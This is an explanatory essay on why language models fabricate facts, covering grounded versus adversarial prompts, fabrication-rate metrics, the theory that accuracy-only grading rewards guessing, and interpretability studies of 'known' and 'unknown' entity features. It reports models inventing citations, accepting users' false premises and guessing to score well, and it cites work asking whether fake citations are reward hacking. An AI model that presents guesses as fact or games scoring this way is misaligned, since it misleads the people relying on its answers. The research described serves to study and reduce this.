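# Why language models fabricate facts, and how supplied evidence and user pressure change the rate

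## What counts as fabrication, and what do "grounded" and "adversarial" mean?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject but occasionally make up court cases or journal articles. This is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Developers try to reduce it by giving the model documents to work from. Users can make it worse, often without meaning to, by the way they ask.

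Suppose a small town's public library opened in 1958, and somebody asks a chatbot for the year. If the person provides no other information, the model has only its training to go on, and it can invent an answer such as "1936". If the person pastes in a leaflet that lists the library's opening hours and fines but no founding year, the model can still answer "1936, according to the leaflet". If the person instead writes: "The library opened in 1931, didn't it? Who cut the ribbon?", the model can accept the wrong year and invent the name of a mayor.

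A fabrication is a specific claim, source or figure that the model presents as fact but that neither the supplied evidence nor the world supports. Because the model must present it as fact, the definition excludes hedged replies, such as "I'm not sure, possibly the 1930s", and abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says the evidence is insufficient. It also excludes lucky guesses. If the model picks a plausible year at random and it happens to be correct, the answer is not counted as a fabrication, even though the model produced it in the same way as a wrong guess. Any definition based only on the output has this weakness.

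"Hallucination" is a broader term than "fabrication", and researchers disagree on its definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles from five large conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish such errors from expressions of uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include anything from an invented source to a hedged claim that turned out to be wrong.

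### True of the world, or supported by the document

Factuality is whether an answer matches the world, and faithfulness is whether it matches a given document. Suppose a model summarises a library's leaflet and adds that the library opened in 1958. If that date is correct but the leaflet doesn't mention it, the addition is factual but not faithful. If the leaflet misprints the date as 1985 and the model copies it, the answer is faithful but false.

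The distinction comes from work on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election. One model's summary correctly added "2016", but it also called the man "Zac Goldwin", and there is no such MP. Human annotators marked up summaries from several systems of that period, which were much weaker than current ones, and over 90% of the material that had no basis in the source articles was wrong.

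Maynez and colleagues thought it acceptable for a model to add true information that is not in the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* counts this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. If a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest summer games, *HalluLens* does not count that as a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but consistent with the training data.

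Much of this disagreement goes away once a test's designers state what they are checking against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask designers to specify which facts count as true, which of those facts the model can see, and which source wins when two conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no address. That reply is an error if the passage overrides real-world facts, but acceptable if real-world facts override the passage. The proposal leaves the choice of rule to the designers, but lets readers see which one they chose.

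A claim is fabricated in the narrow sense only if it fails both tests, so neither the Paris answer nor the copied misprint qualifies. But if the model writes "according to the leaflet, 1958" when the leaflet contains no year, it has fabricated the source, even though the date is true.

### How a document gets into an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in symbols is p(next token | all earlier tokens). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "The library opened in", the continuation has to look like a year. If the training text mentioned this opening often, most of the probability sits on 1958. If it hardly did, the probability spreads over dozens of plausible years, and the procedure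 still returns one of them, in a sentence that looks exactly like the well-informed one. (Why training does not simply teach the model to stop at this point is a separate matter.)

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of facts that a user could check for gaps. Closed-book prompting means asking a model to answer from its weights alone.

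Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents before the model writes its answer. The software splits the documents into passages and scores each one for how well it matches the question. The best few go into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. Bang and colleagues use this kind of search to check claims against Wikipedia, with 256-token passages and the five best matches kept. The model then generates text as before, with the same weights. The passages affect the answer because the model predicts each token from all earlier tokens, which now include the passages. If a passage contains "opened in 1958", 1958 becomes a very probable continuation. A passage containing only opening hours doesn't favour 1958 over 1936.

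Grounded prompting is the broader term, and covers any prompt that supplies evidence, whether from a search, a pasted document or a tool's output. The term describes only the prompt, and the answer may still be wrong. The search may miss the right passage, or the collection may not contain it. Liu and colleagues point out that even with perfect retrieval, a model can misread a passage or fail to resolve a conflict between the passage and what it learned in training.

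### Evidence and stance vary separately

"Grounded" and "adversarial" describe separate properties of a prompt, so a prompt can be both. "Grounded" concerns the evidence in the prompt, which may be sufficient to answer the question, insufficient, absent or wrong. "Adversarial" concerns the user's stance, and a prompt is adversarial if it invites an unsupported claim, such as through a false premise, a planted detail, pushback against a correct answer, an appeal to authority or a demand for an exact figure. The user need not be malicious, since someone who gives a wrong date may just have misremembered it.

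The table crosses the two, with the library as the example. Each cell gives a reply that avoids fabrication.

| Evidence in the prompt | Neutral: "When did it open?" | False premise: "Who opened it in 1931?" | Pushback: "No, it was 1931." | Demand: "Exact date and source, please." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (leaflet has 1958) | 1958 | Correct the year | Keep to 1958 | 1958, citing the leaflet; no invented day |
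| Insufficient (opening hours only) | The leaflet has no year | The leaflet does not support 1931 | Still no support for 1931 | Decline |
| Absent (closed-book) | Answer if known, else decline | Correct or question the year | Keep a well-founded answer | Cite only a source known to exist |
| Wrong (misprint, 1985) | 1985, credited to the leaflet | Point out the conflict with 1985 | Keep crediting 1985 to the leaflet | 1985, citing the leaflet |

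A prompt can be both grounded and adversarial. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The search returns a passage describing Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* with no real capital. The hypothetical model still answers "Freedstadt", accepting the user's false premise even though the passage contains enough evidence to reject it.

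Most experiments cover only one or two cells of this grid. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) gives models documents and asks, without any pressure, about things the documents do not contain. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models a biomedical passage with one reference missing and demands the complete reference, including its identifier, without letting them search the literature. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) keeps the model and the questions fixed and varies whether the prompt asks for citations. This comparison stays within a single row of the grid, so a change in the fabrication rate can be attributed to the change in the prompt.

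Some tests don't fit neatly into one column of the table. Some of Roig's questions concern people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, and Bang and colleagues ask about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The bookshop question is neutral in tone but presupposes that the shop exists, so whether to class such a test as "neutral" or "false premise" is partly a matter of judgment.

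### Why two fabrication rates rarely compare

If a model declines 50 of 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and fabricates 10, its fabrication rate is 10% of all questions, or 20% of the questions it answered. With C for correct answers, W for fabricated ones and A for abstentions, these rates are W/(C+W+A) and W/(C+W). The first equals the second times the share of questions answered. The first is useful for estimating how many fabrications to expect in a week's work, and the second for judging whether to trust a particular answer.

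*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses another denominator. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. By this measure, the invented model scores 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

Models can rank differently depending on whether the fabrication rate is calculated over all responses or only over those where the model answered. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but it declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated in 21.3% of the responses where it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in 13.0% of all responses but hardly ever declined, so it did better than Opus 4.8 among answered requests. A model can also easily get a low rate by not answering. Jackson and colleagues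 calculate that a model that declined every question would have come fourth of 36 on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

The mix of questions matters at least as much. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions have no answer, and the model declined 10 of those and fabricated on the other 10. A test made up of only those 20 would report a fabrication rate of 50%, even though the model behaved the same way. Several studies use this kind of test. Roig, for example, counts fabrication only on questions that the documents cannot answer, and separately reports how well a model extracts facts that are there (Roig calls this score "grounding", but "extraction accuracy" is a clearer name). This design gives a clean measure because any specific answer is an invention, but it doesn't measure how often a user will encounter one. If a model fabricates on half of all unanswerable questions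 and one question in fifty is unanswerable, these fabrications affect 1% of what the user asks.

The designers also have to be sure that the question has no real answer. Naboulsi searched four databases for the title of each supposedly nonexistent work and rejected any candidate with even a partial match. A second check rejected candidates too close in meaning to a real paper.

### Scoring by rule and scoring by model

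One way to decide which answers are fabricated is to apply a fixed rule. Roig builds a database of made-up facts and generates the documents from it with templates, so a script can compare each answer with the database. Topaz and colleagues searched four bibliographic indexes for every title, and people reviewed the near matches. Rules are repeatable, but they measure only what they specify. A real paper missing from all four indexes would count as fabricated. A reference passed as "verifiable" if its title and an identifier led to the same real paper, even if its author list was wrong. Only 51.7% of the author lists checked in that group were correct. Typically, the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented, but the headline rate doesn't count those fabrications.

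Rules for detecting abstention have a similar problem. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants with long-term memory, detects refusals by matching key phrases. If a model declined to answer in words that weren't on the list, the benchmark would count the refusal as a fabrication.

The alternative is to have a second language model, a judge, check the answers. A judge can handle free wording, but it makes mistakes of its own. Bang and colleagues report that theirs was 95.56% accurate in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. At that accuracy, if a model fabricated in 2% of its answers and the judge was equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect answers, the measured rate would be about 6%. This distortion is worst for the models that fabricate least.

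Judges also disagree. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judge models evaluated the same 200 answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 21.5%. There was no answer key, so we can't tell which rate was closer to the truth.

A judge can even change partway through a study. Naboulsi's judge looked up citations on the live web, and its lookups got worse during data collection. It failed to confirm real works and tended to return the verdict "fabricated", so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

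## Why do models guess when they have no evidence?

A language model can write "I don't know" just as it can write any other continuation, and training could make those words the most probable ones whenever the model lacks the fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed explanation of why this often doesn't happen. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a preprint came out in September 2025.

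One explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. On this account, a model that does this well will make up answers about facts it has never seen. Later training could remove the habit, but developers compare models on tests that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses.

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three declined to answer or asked for context.

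### Turning generation into a yes-or-no question

The proof turns the question of what a model will write into the question of whether a given response is valid. It splits all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. It then builds a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can classify these items without extra training because it assigns every text a probability. A text is labeled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and an error otherwise.

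Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The model gives some texts a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the gap between how often the model generates one of these texts and how often the training distribution produces one.

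The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes the model can make. If it labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model labels valid texts as errors, it has given them low probabilities. A calibrated model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total probability, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest.

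Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Every date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels them all as errors and is wrong on the half of the test that consists of the true date. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. Misspellings, however, follow patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv for spelling is close to zero and the bound permits an error rate near zero.

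This argument depends on δ being small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited its training documents. The bound allows this because both models have a large δ, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for text x. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, where the probabilities are unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, slightly raising or lowering s would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to approximate this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

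Measurements on GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit this. Histograms reprinted in OpenAI's preprint show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on rewards for its answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model less calibrated, so the theorem describes pretrained models and not finished chatbots. Kalai and colleagues think a well-trained chatbot should be badly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where the training text would have supplied an answer.

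### Facts that appear once

The bound is more concrete for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

In the proof, the model can memorise every birthday it saw, even those it saw only once. The proof uses the share of birthdays that appear once to estimate how much the data left out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the data never gave. Because the data carry no information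 about these birthdays, in their supplement Kalai and colleagues treat each one as if it were picked after training finished, which means no classifier can do better than a coin flip at judging whether a given date is correct.

In full, with probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The correction terms aren't always small. With a million examples, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%, before subtracting δ. With a billion it guarantees 18.9%. The authors also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about sr, so with enough data the floor is one that a model can actually reach.

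The theorem assumes that every question has one right answer, that this answer is a uniform random draw independent of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes error-free training data and users who ask questions in the same proportions as the data do. Mistakes in the data would raise the real error rate, as would having several ways to write each fact. If the answers aren't independent, the rate could be lower. A library's opening year, for example, isn't a uniform draw, since the town's age and size narrow it down, and a model that picks up on such patterns may have an error rate below the bound.

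Abstentions count as valid responses, and the training data may contain many of them, but this does not stop the model from guessing. A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as the writers of its training text did, and people who write about somebody's birthday usually know the date.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. These results are good evidence for the mechanism because the share of facts seen once and calibration both had the effects the theorem predicts, although a simulation differs greatly from a commercial chatbot.

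The theory fits published references less well. Authors and journals mention a paper in many places, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few references to appear only once, yet models are notorious for fabricating them. They attribute this to the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting has a similar explanation. According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because it processes chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. This explanation is plausible, but almost any error that the count of single appearances fails to predict can be attributed to the model representing facts poorly. The theory can explain fake citations, which cause much of the practical trouble, only after the fact,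 and it doesn't predict how often they occur.

### Why a test rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from asserting falsehoods, and this reduces hallucination. The second step of the argument is about why some hallucination remains.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. Under plain accuracy, L is zero, so the expected score is p, and answering beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

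With a penalty, answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p)L > 0. This rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L). The threshold L/(1 + L) is called t. The results for a model with a 60% chance of being right are as follows.

| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score of answering | Threshold t | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% | Answer |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 50% | Answer |
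| 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 75% | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | 90% | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for "I don't know" and none for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations would probably score 5 or 6.

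Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that guesses more. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

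### Telling the model how it will be scored

Penalizing wrong answers raises a fairness problem, because a model can't know the size of the penalty unless it is in the prompt. The right penalty also depends on the possible harm, since a made-up weight limit for a lift could do much more harm than a made-up acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. The same model can then guess when errors aren't penalized and hold back when they are.

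GPT-5-mini did respond to such a rule. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's. Its error rate more than tripled, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

The main experiment tested whether stated rules would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 the team ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It returns the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table below draws on the scores that Kalai and colleagues report, and each cell gives the result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the scores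 by subtraction, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Right answers, rule unstated | Wrong answers, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
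| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected it. When a wrong answer lost one point, the check improved every score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. The penalty itself is therefore mainly responsible for reversing the incentive. Stating the rule also helped separately, since all four models scored higher when told about the penalty, even without the check, as the last two columns show.

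The authors also report that the check helps when the prompt states a penalty of zero, which means answers are scored on plain accuracy. That comparison deserves less weight because it tests a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so they replaced the check with having the model pick the better of its two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

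These models guessed too much even when given the rule, which complicates the explanation based on incentives. Training on other tests may have reinforced guessing, or the models' estimates of how likely they are to be right may be inaccurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though research on internal signals that track gaps in a model's knowledge is relevant. The experiment also wasn't a controlled comparison between models, because the team used default settings and did not equalise costs.

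### Is fabrication inevitable?

Several researchers, including Xu and colleagues (2024), have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala titled their paper on an early version of the pretraining theorem *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Some of the arguments rest on the limits of computation. No practical program can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so no model can correctly answer every question that requires doing so. Other arguments concern the breadth of a model's outputs. According to OpenAI's preprint, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones.

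The preprint counters that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Its counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Encrypted messages don't force a model to hallucinate either, because declining to decrypt one is a valid response.

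I think the reply refutes the claim that every possible system must fabricate. It does much less to show that a broadly useful chatbot could avoid fabricating, because its counterexample is useless as a chatbot and so illustrates the trade-off with breadth. It is still unclear how many good answers a model has to give up to drop the bad ones. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 10 points and its error rate fell by 19 points.

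Declining at the right moments also takes some skill. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. OpenAI argues that making this estimate takes much less computation than answering accurately. If so, even small models could abstain well.

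### Does grading really shape the models?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that leaderboards shape how finished models behave. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise test scores whenever they choose data, architectures and algorithms. As evidence of the attention these tests get, they note that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results on similar lists of tests. This shows which scores companies advertise, but not how they choose between candidate models, which outsiders rarely see.

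OpenAI's own post is more cautious, saying that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version includes the SimpleQA experiment, but it shows only which procedure scores best under each scoring rule. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare their fabrication rates.

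The release of GPT-5-mini is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. OpenAI released it even though it scored lower on SimpleQA accuracy than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on that test can't have been decisive. Some developers also publish scores that penalize guessing. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the main index of AA-Omniscience also subtracts wrong answers.

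The incentive argument would be stronger if the same all-or-nothing scoring supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, because it would then change the model's weights directly instead of only influencing which model a company ships. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models that score answers during training, and describes models as learning to sound confident because confidence correlates with reward. But it restates the incentive argument without testing it.

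Fabrication can also increase for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) examines fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's preprint, the study found that fine-tuning on facts new to the model could at first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it. One plausible explanation is that such examples teach a model to assert things its weights don't support. The models are now old, but the result points to a cause that better scoring would not remove. Training that rewards agreement with the user may be another such cause.

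The arithmetic still holds for any test that gives an abstention the same zero as an error. I think the pretraining step of the argument is well supported for arbitrary facts. I also think the grading step identifies a real incentive to guess, but nobody in this debate has measured its size. The authors concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well under open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess".

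### What the theory predicts when the prompt contains evidence

The general form of the bound covers responses to prompts, which can include a leaflet or a page of search results. If the leaflet gives the library's opening year, the model doesn't need to have seen that fact in training. If it doesn't, a grader that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess, and OpenAI's preprint makes this point explicitly about retrieval-augmented generation. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounted letters, which aren't caused by a missing document.

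Some questions will stay unanswerable however good search becomes, because nobody published the answer, such as a person's birthday, or because the question is ambiguous. Suppose a model lacks the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on all 30. If a search then finds the answers to 25 of them and the model reads the passages correctly, its fabrication rate over all 100 questions falls from 30% to 5%, but it still fabricates an answer to each of the remaining five.

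## What happens inside a model when it invents instead of declining?

The SimpleQA experiment did not show whether models guess out of habit or because they misjudge what they know. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check whether it differs when a question is unanswerable, and whether that difference affects what the model writes.

### Reading internal activity and changing it

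A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers transform the numbers at one token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something, such as whether a question has an answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that a second, separately trained network picks out. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Both methods show only correlation. For example, a probe could detect the odd wording of unanswerable questions even if that wording didn't affect the model's answer. To test for an effect, researchers intervene by raising, lowering or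 replacing the activity and running the model again. If the answer changes, the activity can influence it, but it may not do so in ordinary use, because a large enough change in activity can disrupt a model in ways that no real prompt would.

### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's feed-forward layers and used it to map which features activate or suppress others on a given prompt. They then tested the maps by intervening in the original model.

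One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a man the model had no information about. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball", the kind of plausible guess that the statistical account of pretraining predicts. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him.

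In the chat version, the question's sports words activated features that favour naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect, so the model apologised instead. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so it appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further. When the user asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a "known answer" group, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

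When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline. For Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher who co-authored the study, these features stayed inactive and the model declined. A familiar name can therefore carry a higher risk of fabrication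 than an obscure one, which may help explain why fake references so often name real researchers.

The "can't answer" features also activate when Claude corrects or questions a user's premise. This suggests Claude could miss a false premise about a famous person in the same way, because the familiar name suppresses the features that would otherwise support a correction. The Batkin and Karpathy experiments don't test this, since neither question contains a false premise.

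The evidence comes from a handful of selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions that worked often required feature activity far above the levels on the original prompts, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

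### Known and unknown names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's small open Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types of entity, some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. As a check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more often active on those titles too.

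The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a large multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Changing the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction reduced refusals much more.

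Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Raising the "unknown" feature through steering also made these heads give less weight to the name, even for entities the model knew. The feature therefore appears to affect recall as well as refusal.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with a stricter control. Steering the model towards familiarity raised the share of fluent answers about unknown people from 27% to 100%, and the model invented biographies for them. Steering equally strongly in random directions degraded the text and never produced a refusal in Polish, so the strength of the steering can't explain the result.

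### Does the model normally use the familiarity signal?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result and then tested whether it reflects how the model normally works. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised Gemma 2 2B's abstention rate from 33% to 79%. They also tried changing the "unknown" feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the level steering reaches, which was higher than any they saw on unedited prompts, raised abstention by 12 points.

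Another test used names with rare aliases, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Using the common name instead of the alias raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. The useful information at that token was therefore outside the "known" feature.

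Che and Li also paired questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and swapped parts of the model's activity between them. Models abstain more on unknown entities, and the table shows the share of this gap in abstention that each swap reproduced or removed. The last two rows use a broader signal, the average difference between a model's activity on known and unknown names.

| Activity swapped | Model | Gap reproduced by adding the "unknown" value | Gap removed by adding the "known" value |
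|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows is statistically distinguishable from zero. In Llama, the average difference was nearly enough to produce the usual level of abstention, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because later layers compensated. Gemma showed roughly the reverse pattern. A swap at a single token can also miss a computation that is spread over several tokens.

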